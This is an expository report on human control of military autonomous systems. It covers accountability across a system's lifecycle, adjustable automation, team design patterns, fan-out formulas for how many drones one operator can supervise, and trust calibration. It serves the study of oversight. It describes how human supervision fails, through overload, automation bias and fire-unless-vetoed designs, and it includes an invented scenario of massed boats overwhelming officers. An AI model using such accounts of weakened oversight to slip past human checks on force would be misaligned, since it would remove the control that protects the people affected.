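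Flemisch and colleagues compare intelligent machines with horses. A rider needs reins, but also training, trust and some understanding of the animal. People trained animals to be as predictable as possible, and always knew that this had limits. Flemisch and colleagues argue that engineers became less willing to deal with unpredictable behaviour as they turned to mechanical systems in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. AI has made that willingness useful again, although an AI system, unlike a horse, can be replaced by a new version overnight.

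The crew should also know who may change the gun's limits, who may switch it off and whom to ask when its behaviour seems odd. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* recommends giving commanders access to expert advice on the AI and recording who is accountable for its effects while the system is in use.

Even with clear roles, an officer isn't really free to refuse the machine's advice if doing so is bad for their career. Flemisch has described an air defence officer who must decide whether to shoot down an aircraft on the advice of an AI system. Suppose the advice is to fire. If the officer follows it and destroys an airliner, they can cite the recommendation in their defence. If they refuse and the aircraft turns out to be an attacker, they have overruled an expensive system that was right. An officer who expects the organisation to blame them more for the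 second mistake has a reason to fire even when they have doubts.

Commanders can reduce this pressure by judging a decision on what the officer could have known at the time, and by applying the same standard whether the officer accepted or refused the recommendation. Officers may still face consequences for carelessness, and refusing every recommendation without looking at it is as careless as accepting them all.

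The same paper calls for a culture that supports accountability, and for ways to report mistakes, loss of control, ethical concerns and misuse. These aims can conflict, because people who expect punishment often keep quiet, which limits what the organisation can learn. Civil aviation has dealt with a similar problem by protecting people who report honest mistakes, but not those who deliberately break the rules. An armed force could do the same, although secrecy would make it harder to share the reports with manufacturers and allies.

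### Who is responsible when many people share control?

One objection to the lifecycle approach is that involving more people in control could make it harder to hold any one of them responsible for harm. Suppose the gun sinks a fishing boat. The engineers met the contract, the testers used the agreed scenarios, the planner relied on the official chart, and the officer approved a target that the software had marked as hostile. Each contributed a little, and each can blame someone else. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*: a group causes serious harm, but no member seems to have had enough knowledge and influence to deserve the blame.

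Spreading control over more people is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because it makes a system safer only when each of them does the job properly. Suppose three reviewers each miss one dangerous flaw in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same flaw only once in a thousand cases. But if they all rely on the same outdated chart, or each works less carefully because two others will also check, the figure could be much closer to one in ten.

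NATO researchers recommend, among other measures, that armed forces set clear lines of accountability and record who answers for what. An inquiry can then find out who approved the chart, and the person approving it knows beforehand that their name will be on it. These records help expose bad work that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but they help less when everyone did an adequate job and the combined result was still disastrous.

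Flemisch and colleagues add a philosophical argument that a person can be responsible for a harm they could no longer prevent when it happened. Their example is a drunk driver who causes a crash. The driver may have been too drunk to see or avoid the danger, but we still blame them because they chose to drink when they knew they would have to drive. By the same reasoning, an official who bought a gun knowing that its display was unreadable can share responsibility for a death years later.

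This is a good reply to the view that only the last person to touch the system can be at fault. But the drunk driver was the person who made the choice and the person who knew the risk, and in a large project those may be different people. An engineer who knows that the software works poorly in fog may have no say in where the navy sends the ship, and the admiral who sends it into fog may never have heard of the weakness. The argument applies to the admiral only if someone passed the warning on or the admiral should have asked. Much of the lifecycle work involves passing on such information, so it can reduce the problem of many hands as well as add to it.

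This approach is weakest against harm that nobody could have foreseen. In May 2010, interactions among many automated trading programs contributed to a stock market "flash crash", and regulators introduced extra rules afterwards. Military systems could interact in unexpected ways too. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* warns that people may control each system separately and still lose control of the combination, and lists this among the challenges needing further work.

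The navy could partly remedy this by making a named person responsible for the combination, with the duty to have it tested and the authority to keep the systems apart. That person would be answerable for connecting the gun to a neighbouring ship's drones if the two had never been tested together, even if nobody could have predicted the exact failure. They would need enough time and expert help to make a real decision, and the freedom to delay an operation, because otherwise the change would only shift blame to someone more senior.

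## How should people and autonomous systems divide the work?

An armed force can hold an officer responsible for a task only if someone has assigned it to that officer. Designers used to divide the steps of a ship's defence between the crew and the software only once, before delivery. The HFM-247 task group studied how people and machines could change that division during a mission.

### From fixed levels to adjustable collaboration

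Engineers have long described such divisions as *levels of automation*. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in a 1978 study of undersea robots. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10, it acts and ignores the person. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A ship's software could then have a high level for detecting boats and a low one for firing at them.

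A level that designers fix in advance suits some circumstances better than others. An officer can approve the software's label for each of three boats, but probably not for each of forty. If the software labels every boat itself, the crew can cope with forty but may be out of practice when the software fails. The scale also leaves out the information that the person and the machine need about each other's work. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the US military stop using levels of autonomy. It thought they drew too much attention to the computer and too little to its collaboration with the operator.

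*Human-Autonomy Teaming: Supporting Dynamically Adjustable Collaboration* (Shively, 2017) is a progress report from NASA's Ames centre to HFM-247, a NATO group that worked on collaboration between people and autonomous systems. The NASA team aimed to develop a conceptual model of teaming, test it in experiments, produce reusable patterns, and build a software agent that other projects could adopt. In the model, automation communicates in terms of goals and gives the reasons for its recommendations, so that people can rely on it when they have good grounds to and focus their supervision on the functions that need it.

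A notation from the same period separates *workers* from *tools*. A worker understands the objective and can take some initiative in pursuing it, while a tool only does what a worker sets it to do. Some advanced software counts as a worker. NASA researchers used a related set of symbols, for people, cognitive agents and automated tools, to plan for airliners with only one pilot on board. A dispatcher on the ground normally looks after several of these flights at once. If a flight needs more help, a ground pilot joins it and can fly the aircraft remotely. If the dispatcher or the automation finds that the onboard pilot is incapacitated, the ground pilot takes command. Everyone knows in advance what triggers this change and who takes over.

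### Who changes the division?

The person changes the division of work in *adaptable* control, while the machine changes it in *adaptive* control, for example when it detects that the operator is falling behind.

With adaptable control, operators reassign the work themselves, which makes it easier for them to know who is doing what, but they have to do it just when they are busiest. With adaptive control, the system reassigns the work for them, but it may get their needs wrong. If an officer stares at one boat for ten seconds without touching the console, the software might treat careful thought as overload and take the task away.

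German researchers tested an adaptive planning agent with military helicopter pilots who also had to plan missions for several uncrewed vehicles. The agent worked at three levels of automation and gave more or less help as the situation required. The pilots benefited most when time was short and their workload was high. In another experiment, military pilots in a helicopter simulator used an agent that helped them handle other units' requests to use the drones. Higher automation improved performance but reduced the pilots' awareness of the situation. The reduced awareness may not matter while the agent works well, but it makes taking over harder.

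The NASA experiment in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* left more of the initiative to the person. Participants at a ground station followed flights and handled diversions, with and without teaming features. With the features on, they could see the factors behind the software's choice of airport and change how much each factor counted. They preferred this version and said it reduced their workload and gave them enough awareness for the task. These findings are mostly the participants' own ratings, which are weak evidence that they made better decisions.

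*Plays* can make adaptable control quicker. A play is a named plan that an operator can call and amend, as a coach does in American football. Christopher Miller and Parasuraman developed the idea for people who supervise several machines. On the warship, an officer might call "inspect" and point at a boat. The software would choose a drone, plan its route and start the camera, and the officer could then tell the drone to stay 500 metres away. The officer can leave most of the details to the software, or specify all of them if the boat is unusual.

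In 2005, Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested plays in *RoboFlag*, a simulated game of capture the flag in which each participant supervised up to eight robots. Some participants could only call plays, some could only steer the robots point by point, and others could do both. Those who could do both succeeded more often and finished sooner. IMPACT, a US military project from the same years as HFM-247, extended plays to base defence, with one operator supervising twelve simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. A play's designer can't anticipate every situation, so operators need a quick way to stop a play partway through if it doesn't fit.

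A *working agreement* specifies which tasks the person does, which the machine does, and when this changes. It covers more than a single job. Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues described it as a design pattern in 2017. An officer could agree before a watch that the software will label boats by itself once there are more than ten, but will never label one as hostile. The machine then makes the change, as in adaptive control, but under a rule the officer has accepted. This seems better than letting the software guess when help is needed or making a busy officer ask for it, provided officers can revise the agreement when it works badly.

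Researchers still don't know which conditions should trigger a change in how people and autonomous systems divide the work. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* introduces STAR-SKY, a testbed for studying how to adjust autonomy during a task. The testbed's designers want to know how factors such as fatigue, trust, task complexity and military doctrine should affect the division, but so far they have only pilot data.

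### What a team design pattern records

At the HFM-300 symposium in 2018, a TNO team presented *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming*. The paper described SAIL, a software layer that adds teaming functions to existing AI systems, and a first prototype of it. Such a layer can pass messages and keep track of tasks, but designers still have to decide which tasks people and AI systems should each do.

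*Team design patterns* are reusable descriptions of those decisions. The idea comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who collected proven solutions to recurring problems in buildings and towns. In 2019, Van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson proposed a graphical language for human-machine teams. Its pictures show people and machines working separately or together, and distinguish *direct work*, which advances the task itself, from *indirect work*, which helps the team do it, such as briefing a colleague. They can also show someone on standby who may have to step in.

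A more formal text accompanies each picture. Van Diggelen's slides give the entry for *teleoperation*, in which a person drives a machine from a distance:

| Field | Entry for teleoperation |
|---|---|
| Use when | The machine has limited autonomy and skilled operators are available |
| Positive effect | Control rests clearly with one person |
| Negative effect | The operator has a heavy workload |
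| Example | Flying a drone remotely |
| Person's work | Teleoperating, a cognitive task, with an engagement of 1.0 |
| Machine's work | Carrying out instructions, a physical task, with an engagement of 1.0; teleoperating, with an engagement of 0.1 |

The fields that describe when to use a pattern and what its negative effects are will probably be the most useful to a buyer. A manufacturer's brochure would mention the clear point of control but might not mention that the operator gets exhausted. The engagement figures can help a team compare two designs on paper, but they are less exact than they look, because a designer can write "0.1" without measuring anyone's attention.

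Designers can combine patterns by nesting them or arranging them in sequence. In a nested pattern, one actor is itself a team. For example, a ship's officer may supervise a helicopter in which a pilot and a planning agent divide the work between them. In a sequence, a stated event causes each change of pattern. A drone might search by itself until it finds a boat, and then an operator might steer the drone.

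The language has to be simple enough for an admiral and an engineer to discuss the same picture, and structured enough for the engineer to turn it into a specification. A project team could use it to debate an awkward handover before anyone writes the software. But the pattern can't show whether a tired officer will notice the handover, so the team still has to test that.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) still uses levels of automation, combining them with team design patterns in a proposed shared language for adaptive automation. The combination makes sense because a level quickly shows how much the machine does, while a pattern can describe how and when that changes.

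### Five patterns of control

Van Diggelen and colleagues used the approach in 2024 to describe five patterns for human control of military systems. They focused mainly on the mental demands each pattern places on the operator and on what it requires of the surroundings.

| Pattern | What the people need | How predictable the situation must be | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One person, in real time | An accurate picture of the surroundings and the machine | Least, because the operator can respond to surprises; the radio link must work | A small reconnaissance drone |
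| 2. Several people, in real time | A complete picture between them, and time to share it | As for pattern 1 | The Reaper, a large armed drone |
| 3. Exact instructions in advance | The ability to foresee every morally important situation | Very: events must match the plan | The Harpy, which searches for enemy radars |
| 4. A goal in advance | The same foresight, and an understanding of how the system pursues its goal | Quite: the user must be able to foresee both the conditions and the system's behaviour | A car's navigation system |
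| 5. Human-machine teaming | Justified trust in the whole team, and readiness to step in | Less than for patterns 3 and 4, because the team can coordinate as events change | Two soldiers and two robots searching a house |

In the first two patterns, people need *situation awareness*, or an accurate picture of events. Van Diggelen and colleagues add a moral element, so a drone operator must also notice when the camera is intruding on someone's privacy. They consider the Reaper drone to be under meaningful control because its crew is well trained and has good video and a secure satellite link. Training and equipment help the crew build a complete picture but don't guarantee it.

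Patterns 3 and 4 depend on *anticipatory awareness*, the ability to imagine situations that might arise later. A designer can make this easier, as with the Harpy. It searches for at most two hours, so the person who launches it doesn't need to predict anything beyond that. Its makers also didn't design it for unpredictable places such as cities.

Pattern 4 gives the machine more freedom. A driver using a navigation system doesn't know the route in advance, but does know that it will follow roads and comply with traffic rules. The 2017 film *Slaughterbots* shows a much more dangerous example, a fictional microdrone that receives a photograph of a face and kills the person who matches it. Its user would have to know what it does when the target is in a crowd, has a lookalike or is partly hidden. Van Diggelen and colleagues think users are unlikely to know all this, and conclude that people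 couldn't sufficiently control the weapon.

Their account of prior control can make meaningful human control depend on luck. Suppose an operator sends a drone over a village on a route that avoids sacred buildings, and the drone meets a funeral procession. On their account, the operator failed to anticipate this and may have lost meaningful control. Another operator could prepare in the same way and give the same instructions, but avoid that judgement because the drone met no funeral. It would be fairer to ask whether the operator's forecast was well founded when the drone took off, and whether the drone had a safe response to something nobody had foreseen.

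The patterns are numbered from one to five in order of increasing complexity, not quality. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend a higher-numbered pattern only for a compelling reason, such as a broken radio link or too many machines to steer. Higher patterns need more sophisticated software and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The list isn't complete. The patterns are based on three choices, which are what people control, when they control it, and who controls it. Each choice has three options, which gives 27 combinations. The list leaves out, for example, lane assistance in a car, where the driver and software steer together in real time.

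Van Diggelen and colleagues judged the fifth pattern "not yet feasible" because AI systems showed only elementary team behaviour. They cited a 2023 paper on how far language models were from understanding other minds. Models have improved a great deal since, so this limit may no longer hold. But a model that converses well may still fail to interrupt an officer at the right moment, and designers would have to test that separately.

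### A pattern for a ship and a swarm of boats

The following example is invented, since Van Diggelen's slides don't include a worked-out pattern for the small-boat scenario. It builds on the *mixed control pattern* from *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, in which the machine does tasks that involve no moral decision and a person takes over when one arises.

While the boats are far away, the software detects and tracks them, suggests what each might be and puts the most urgent first. One officer monitors the picture, and another sends the helicopter to look at doubtful boats. Only a person may decide that a boat is hostile.

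The software hands a boat over to the officer based on how soon it will arrive. Suppose the officer needs 60 seconds to judge a boat, the crew needs another 60 to warn it and see whether it turns away, and the navy wants 30 in reserve. The software must call the officer at least 150 seconds before the boat reaches the line where the captain would have to stop it. A boat covers about 3.1 kilometres in that time at 40 knots, but only about 600 metres at 8 knots, so triggering the handover at a fixed distance would give too little warning of fast boats or too many alarms about slow ones. If the crew first notices a fast boat when it is 90 seconds from the line, the handover is already a minute late.

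The software also calls the officer if it can't identify a boat or if a boat suddenly changes its behaviour. The officer can take over at any time without waiting for a call. From then on, the officer judges that boat, and the software continues to track the others.

If the officer doesn't answer within 20 seconds, the call goes to the second officer. If neither answers, the software may sound the horn and turn the ship within limits the captain has set, but the gun doesn't fire. An officer's silence must never count as approval, because that would make the arrangement level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Holding fire could mean losing the ship, so a navy might choose the opposite default for an incoming missile, but it should make that choice openly and in advance.

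An attacker who knows this pattern could send ten boats across the line together. At 60 seconds each, one officer would need ten minutes to judge them all. The crew would have to bring in more officers, or the captain would have to move the ship away earlier.

The software's ranking already affects who might get hurt, which weakens the pattern's other assumption, that people can separate moral tasks from the rest. An officer may not examine an attacker's boat in time if the software wrongly ranks it last, and a nervous officer may be more likely to fire at a fishing boat that it ranks first. Designers therefore have to test the sorting as carefully as the gun, and let the officer look at boats that the software classifies as harmless.

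### Moral decisions in medical triage

Van der Waa and colleagues tested a related set of patterns on a medical problem. Their earlier paper, *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2020), described four patterns, using surgical robots and surveillance drones as examples, but these were not tested with people.

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021) reports an experiment that simulated triage, in which medical staff decide who gets treatment first. Health-care professionals worked with an artificial agent under time pressure, without enough resources to follow every medical guideline for every patient. They tried three team designs that gave the agent increasing autonomy. In the first, the agent advised the person on decisions. In the second, the person and the agent divided the patients. In the third, the agent made the decisions under the person's supervision.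 The agent could explain its reasoning in all three designs.

The participants found the simulation believable. They felt in control of the team's moral conduct when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences appeared much later. They made little use of the explanations during the task, although they later called them useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that time pressure or excessive trust in the agent may have kept them from using the explanations more.

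The first result suggests a risk in prior control. An officer who sets a robot's limits the night before may greatly influence what happens but feel less responsible than the officer who presses the button. Showing planners the results of their decisions, for instance in rehearsals and debriefs, might help. Explanations were little used, which suggests that a long text on an officer's screen won't contribute much to control when a boat is 90 seconds away.

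The experiment was exploratory and involved a small group of specialists. Much of the evidence came from what they reported, and people can feel in control when they aren't. The experiment can't establish which team design saves more lives, or whether soldiers under fire would behave like medical staff in a simulator.

Researchers have since applied language models to similar problems. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) gave open models 62 triage scenarios and used prompts to steer their decisions towards attributes such as fairness. They tested the models' choices but did not study how medics would work with them. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a British trial with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that does involve medics. DARPA's *In the Moment* programme investigates whether people are more willing to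 delegate risky decisions to an AI that reflects their own preferences and priorities. Such an AI may also share their mistakes, which they would have less reason to notice, so their willingness to delegate is a poor measure of whether delegation is wise.

The largest experiments on working with language-model agents are civilian. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,310 people to work on advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The human-AI teams produced more per person and wrote better text, while the human teams made better images. These results are weak evidence for how an officer and an agent should divide an urgent decision about force, because an advertising team can throw away a bad draft and nobody was trying to deceive the teams.

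### Is a machine a teammate?

Many researchers in this field call an autonomous system a *teammate*, but others think the word is misleading. One argument for using it is that a team's performance depends on more than each member's ability. A fast computer and an experienced officer can do badly together if each waits for the other to act. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that a team is usually defined as people or systems that depend on each other and have to coordinate, so not every member has to be human.

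The comparison has also produced usable requirements. Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out three in their 2014 work on *coactive design*, a method that starts from how people and machines depend on each other:

- *Observability* means that each can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing. The officer can see which boats the software is tracking, and the software registers which boat the officer is examining.
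- *Predictability* means that each can anticipate the other well enough to plan around it. The officer knows that the gun will stop if a boat turns away.
- *Directability* means that each can influence the other. The officer can take a boat off the target list, and the software can draw the officer's attention to a new one.

A designer can test all three, for example by stopping a simulation and asking the officer what the gun will do next. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, turns this kind of research into requirements that engineers can adapt to their own projects, and includes a method for consulting users. A buyer could write such requirements into a contract, whereas a requirement that the system be "a good teammate" would be too vague to use.

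The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should build powerful tools that people control, and that thinking of machines as teammates leads to worse designs. A human colleague understands why a mission matters, can often tell when an order makes no sense, and can answer for a mistake in court. An operator who hears software called a "teammate" may expect it to do some of these things, though it can do none of them. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* uses the language of teams but gives every moral decision to the human, who therefore bears all the moral responsibility, which is unusual for a team.

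Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, add that a machine's goals come from whoever designed or owns it, and their aims may differ from those of the person working with it. On a warship, the manufacturer and the navy decide what counts as success for the software. If they reward it for intercepting attackers quickly, it may lead an officer to decide too soon, and calling the software a colleague makes that influence harder to see.

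The critics are right about accountability, but the requirements are still worth keeping because they would also improve a system regarded as a tool. The word "team" does the most harm in training and investigations. Instructors should tell a crew exactly what the software can notice and what it will do if nobody answers, and an inquiry that blames "the team" should have to name the people in it.

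## How many systems can one operator supervise?

A team design can reserve every decision about force for an officer, but the officer's control can still become nominal if the workload is too heavy or too light for them to stay attentive. An overloaded officer may start approving whatever the software recommends, because looking properly at one boat means ignoring four others. An officer with almost nothing to do may stop watching. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, note that people lose track of a situation under a heavy load because tasks compete for their attention, and under a light one because they become bored and complacent.

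### Measuring workload

*Mental workload*, or cognitive load, is the demand that a person's tasks place on their limited capacity to think. The Government of Canada's *Future soldier technologies* (2020) describes it more simply as the number of things a soldier has to consider at once. A count can mislead, though, because one ambiguous boat may take more thought than five obvious ones.

The cheapest way to measure an operator's workload is a questionnaire. The widely used NASA Task Load Index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In a French army study of soldiers doing several tasks at once, each scale runs from 0 to 100, according to the study's entry in the trial registry MedPath. A higher number is always worse, even on the performance scale, where 0 means the task went well. People usually fill in the questionnaire after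 the task, when they may have forgotten the worst minute or not want to admit they struggled.

A *secondary task* measures an operator's workload during the main job. In trials by Canada's defence research agency, a device on the soldier's wrist vibrated every 18 to 30 seconds. A soldier who responds late or not at all probably has little attention to spare from the main job. The US National Academies objected, in an appendix on measuring soldiers' workload, that an artificial extra task distracts soldiers from their real one and is unnecessary when other measures exist. That is a good reason not to use the device on a live operation, but a weaker reason not to use it in a simulator.

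Physiological sensors can measure mental effort without interrupting the operator. Mental effort tends to make the heartbeat more regular and changes how the eyes move. But these measures can disagree. In a study led by Tripp, people did easier and harder intelligence analysis tasks. The harder tasks affected their performance, their NASA workload ratings and the timing of their eye movements, but had no significant effect on heart rate or its variability.

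A NATO task group, HFM-319, reviewed methods of measuring cognitive load for soldiers on foot. In *Measuring the Cognitive Load on the Soldier* (2025), Hollands, Albentosa and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires, performance measures and physiological signs, and checking where they disagree. They found little research on people who move around a lot in realistic conditions, and the available methods still have serious problems in large field exercises. Most of the methods work indoors, where people move less. It should therefore be easier to measure the workload of a naval officer at a console than that of a soldier running through a wood.

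### Measuring situation awareness

Workload doesn't show whether the officer has understood events correctly. Researchers usually divide *situation awareness* into noticing what is there, understanding it, and foreseeing what will happen next. An officer may notice a boat and understand that it is fishing, yet fail to foresee that it will cross the ship's path.

The engineer Mica Endsley developed a common test of situation awareness in which the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the participant where everything is and where it is heading. Participants can also rate their own awareness, but they can't take into account a boat they never noticed. An officer can have a manageable workload and still badly misunderstand the situation, so a good workload score alone is weak evidence of control.

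### The fan-out estimate

In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University studied how many robots one person could operate at once, a number they called *fan-out*. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) treated it as one measure of how much attention a robot demands, and *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) described how to measure it.

Estimating how many systems one operator can supervise requires two quantities. *Neglect tolerance* is how long a system can go without human attention before its performance falls below an agreed minimum. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to restore performance, including the time to work out what is wrong. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues measured neglect tolerance by using a secondary task to draw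 the operator's attention away from the robot and observing how the robot's performance changed.

Suppose a drone can follow a boat for 120 seconds before it needs help, and an officer needs 30 seconds to help it. Each drone then has a cycle of 150 seconds and takes up 30 seconds of the officer's time. Dividing the whole cycle by the officer's share of it gives the number of drones:

systems per operator = (neglect tolerance + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect tolerance / interaction time + 1

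For these drones, the number is 120 / 30 + 1 = 5. While the first drone operates by itself for 120 seconds, the officer can help four others for 30 seconds each, then return to the first just as it needs help again.

Each drone in the example takes up 20% of the officer's time, so five drones leave no free time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy for more than 70% of the time. Three drones keep the officer busy for 60% of the time and four for 80%. On that evidence, the officer should supervise no more than three, even if nothing unexpected happens.

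The answer also depends on who sets the minimum performance and for what purpose. The drone may stay close to its planned route for 120 seconds, but after 20 seconds there may be doubt about whether it is following the right boat. If the minimum is based on following the right boat, the estimate is 20 / 30 + 1, or about 1.7, so the officer can supervise only one drone. Some researchers have proposed an *ethical neglect tolerance*, which would base the minimum on moral risk.

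### Adding the time spent waiting

A drone that needs help doesn't always get it immediately. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three reasons for the delay. The operator may be busy with another vehicle, so a queue forms. The operator may not have noticed the problem. And once the operator does turn to the vehicle, it still has to wait while they think and act. They count that last delay as part of interaction time and add the other two to the denominator:

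systems per operator = neglect tolerance / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 30 seconds for help, the estimate falls from five to 120 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 3. The formula counts waiting time the same as work time, which is crude because an officer may be helping one drone while another waits. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as a more cautious upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

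Even this limit can be too high when several systems need help at once, because it is based on an average wait. If all five drones need help together, the last waits 120 seconds while the officer helps the other four. Requests that come at random cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose each of the five drones independently needs help 20% of the time. At any given moment, there is about a 26% chance that two or more need help and about a 33% chance that none does, so the same officer is sometimes overloaded and sometimes idle.

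In combat, calls probably won't be independent, because a jammer or a bank of fog can affect every drone in the area at once. The waiting time also grows with the number of drones, because more drones form longer queues. A navy that measures it with four drones therefore can't simply put the result into the formula to find out whether eight would be safe.

### Four aircraft in a simulator

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting with 12 people, most of them officers in training or on active duty. None had operated drones on real missions, but nine had flown aircraft. Each participant supervised four simulated aircraft that attacked air defences. The aircraft flew themselves along a planned route, and the participant changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Everyone did one half-hour session with seven such changes and another with thirteen.

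The participants used four versions of the planning software, with three people on each. The simplest showed the schedule as a table. The second showed it as a coloured timeline. The third also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them. The fourth showed the timeline but armed and fired the weapons itself, unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Most of the waiting time, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, was due to people not noticing that an aircraft needed their attention. Some forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, and some let an aircraft fly into a dangerous area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, the predicted number of aircraft per person fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

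The version that gave recommendations did surprisingly badly. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, lost track of the aircraft and then faced long queues when several difficult changes came late in the session. Following the software's advice to fix one busy period sometimes created another. An assistant meant to save attention can therefore use it up, although three people per version is far too few to show how often this would happen.

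The version that fired automatically unless the participant objected, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, reduced the estimate least, by 36%. This was partly because the participant no longer had to decide to fire each shot. If two aircraft prepare to fire at the same time, the participant has 30 seconds to judge both targets. A navy that judged designs only by how many aircraft one person can supervise would rate this one best, even though it gives that person less control over each shot.

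Switching between vehicles also takes time, because the operator has to remember what the next aircraft was doing and why before they can help it. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure this delay, because mouse movements showed which aircraft a person had selected but not when they had understood its problem. In the earlier example, an extra 10 seconds of reorientation at each switch would raise interaction time to 40 seconds and reduce the estimate from five drones to four, without counting any waiting time.

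### Why the published numbers differ

Cummings and Mitchell's review of earlier simulations found that operators controlled from one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. The later IMPACT project matched the upper figure for aircraft, with twelve vehicles per operator. Olsen and Wood got a similar result with simulated search robots. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), they found that adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight, and they thought that this point depended heavily on the task.

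The spread is unsurprising, since steering an aircraft by hand takes almost constant attention and changing its destination takes very little. Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman found that the design of the controls also strongly affected how many robots people could handle and how well they did the task. It therefore made sense for the HFM-170 task group to develop and demonstrate interfaces for supervising several vehicles. But a result from one of these interfaces applies only to that interface, those vehicles and that mission, so a navy can't use it as a general staffing rule.

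A count of vehicles also doesn't measure how well an operator supervises them. Someone may keep twelve drones in the air but notice fewer of the drones' mistakes than with four. A staffing study should therefore report both how many vehicles completed the mission and how missed problems and wrong approvals change as the number of vehicles rises.

### Swarms and AI assistants

One person can direct a very large swarm by giving orders to the whole group. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* used large numbers of simple simulated robots with no autonomy, and found that in some tasks performance did not plateau as robots were added. The usual fan-out formula doesn't fit this kind of group control. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, criticises the older models for covering only one-to-one interaction.

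In 2021, in the final field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, one commander directed a real swarm of more than 100 air and ground robots, mostly by assigning ready-made tactics to groups of them. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues used body sensors to estimate the commander's workload. The estimate often rose above their overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

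This is good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots, but not that the person can judge what each of them does. If each of 100 armed drones needed one 30-second human decision an hour, the officer would spend 50 minutes of every hour on decisions, or 83% of the time, which is above the 70% mark. To stay below that mark, the officer could make a decision for each drone only about once every 71 minutes. A swarm can grow far beyond the old limits if its members rarely need individual judgement, as when they map an empty stretch of sea. If they have to tell fishing boats from attackers, the officer must judge each doubtful case, and the old limits apply again.

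An AI assistant could help by sorting the calls and summarising each problem. If it cut interaction time from 30 seconds to 10, the formula would give a limit of 120 / 10 + 1 = 13 drones instead of five. But if the officer needed another 20 seconds to check the summary against the video, interaction time would return to 30 seconds and the limit to five. The assistant raises the limit when it does work that the officer can safely stop doing, such as finding the right camera picture, but much of the time it saves is lost when the officer still has to check its conclusions.

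Better drones may not raise the limit as much as their makers expect, because the operator has to know how long to leave them alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) divides neglect tolerance into the time a robot can manage by itself and the time the operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The paper's own model, which includes the operator's estimate, was more accurate. The further that estimate was from the robot's real ability, the further people fell short of the theoretical limit.

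In the earlier example, each drone can manage alone for 120 seconds. An officer who checks each drone after only 60 seconds can supervise just 60 / 30 + 1 = 3 drones. An officer who leaves each drone for 240 seconds seems able to supervise nine, but every drone then spends half of that time below the agreed minimum.

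## How can an operator trust a system the right amount?

An officer can rely on a drone too little, by checking it too soon, or too much, by leaving it too long. *Trust calibration* is researchers' term for how well a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability in the situation at hand. Even with plenty of time and a working stop button, an officer with poor calibration can use them on the wrong boat.

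### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Trust* is an attitude. In an influential 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See defined it as the belief that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and could hurt that person. *Reliance* is what the person does, such as accepting the software's label for a boat without looking at the video. *Reliability* is how often the system is right.

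A navy can't find out how carefully its officers supervise software just by asking how much they trust it. An overloaded officer may accept the software's labels despite distrusting them, and an officer who trusts the software completely may still check every label because the captain has ordered it.

Over-reliance often takes the form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, when an officer follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when an officer misses an attacker because the software raised no alarm. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone on board. According to the paper,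 the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

Trust is harder to calibrate when a system's reliability varies with conditions. For example, a hypothetical system that labels vehicles near a desert base as civilian or military is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in dust. Its operator learned to use it in clear weather, and is less accurate than the system in those conditions but more accurate in dust.

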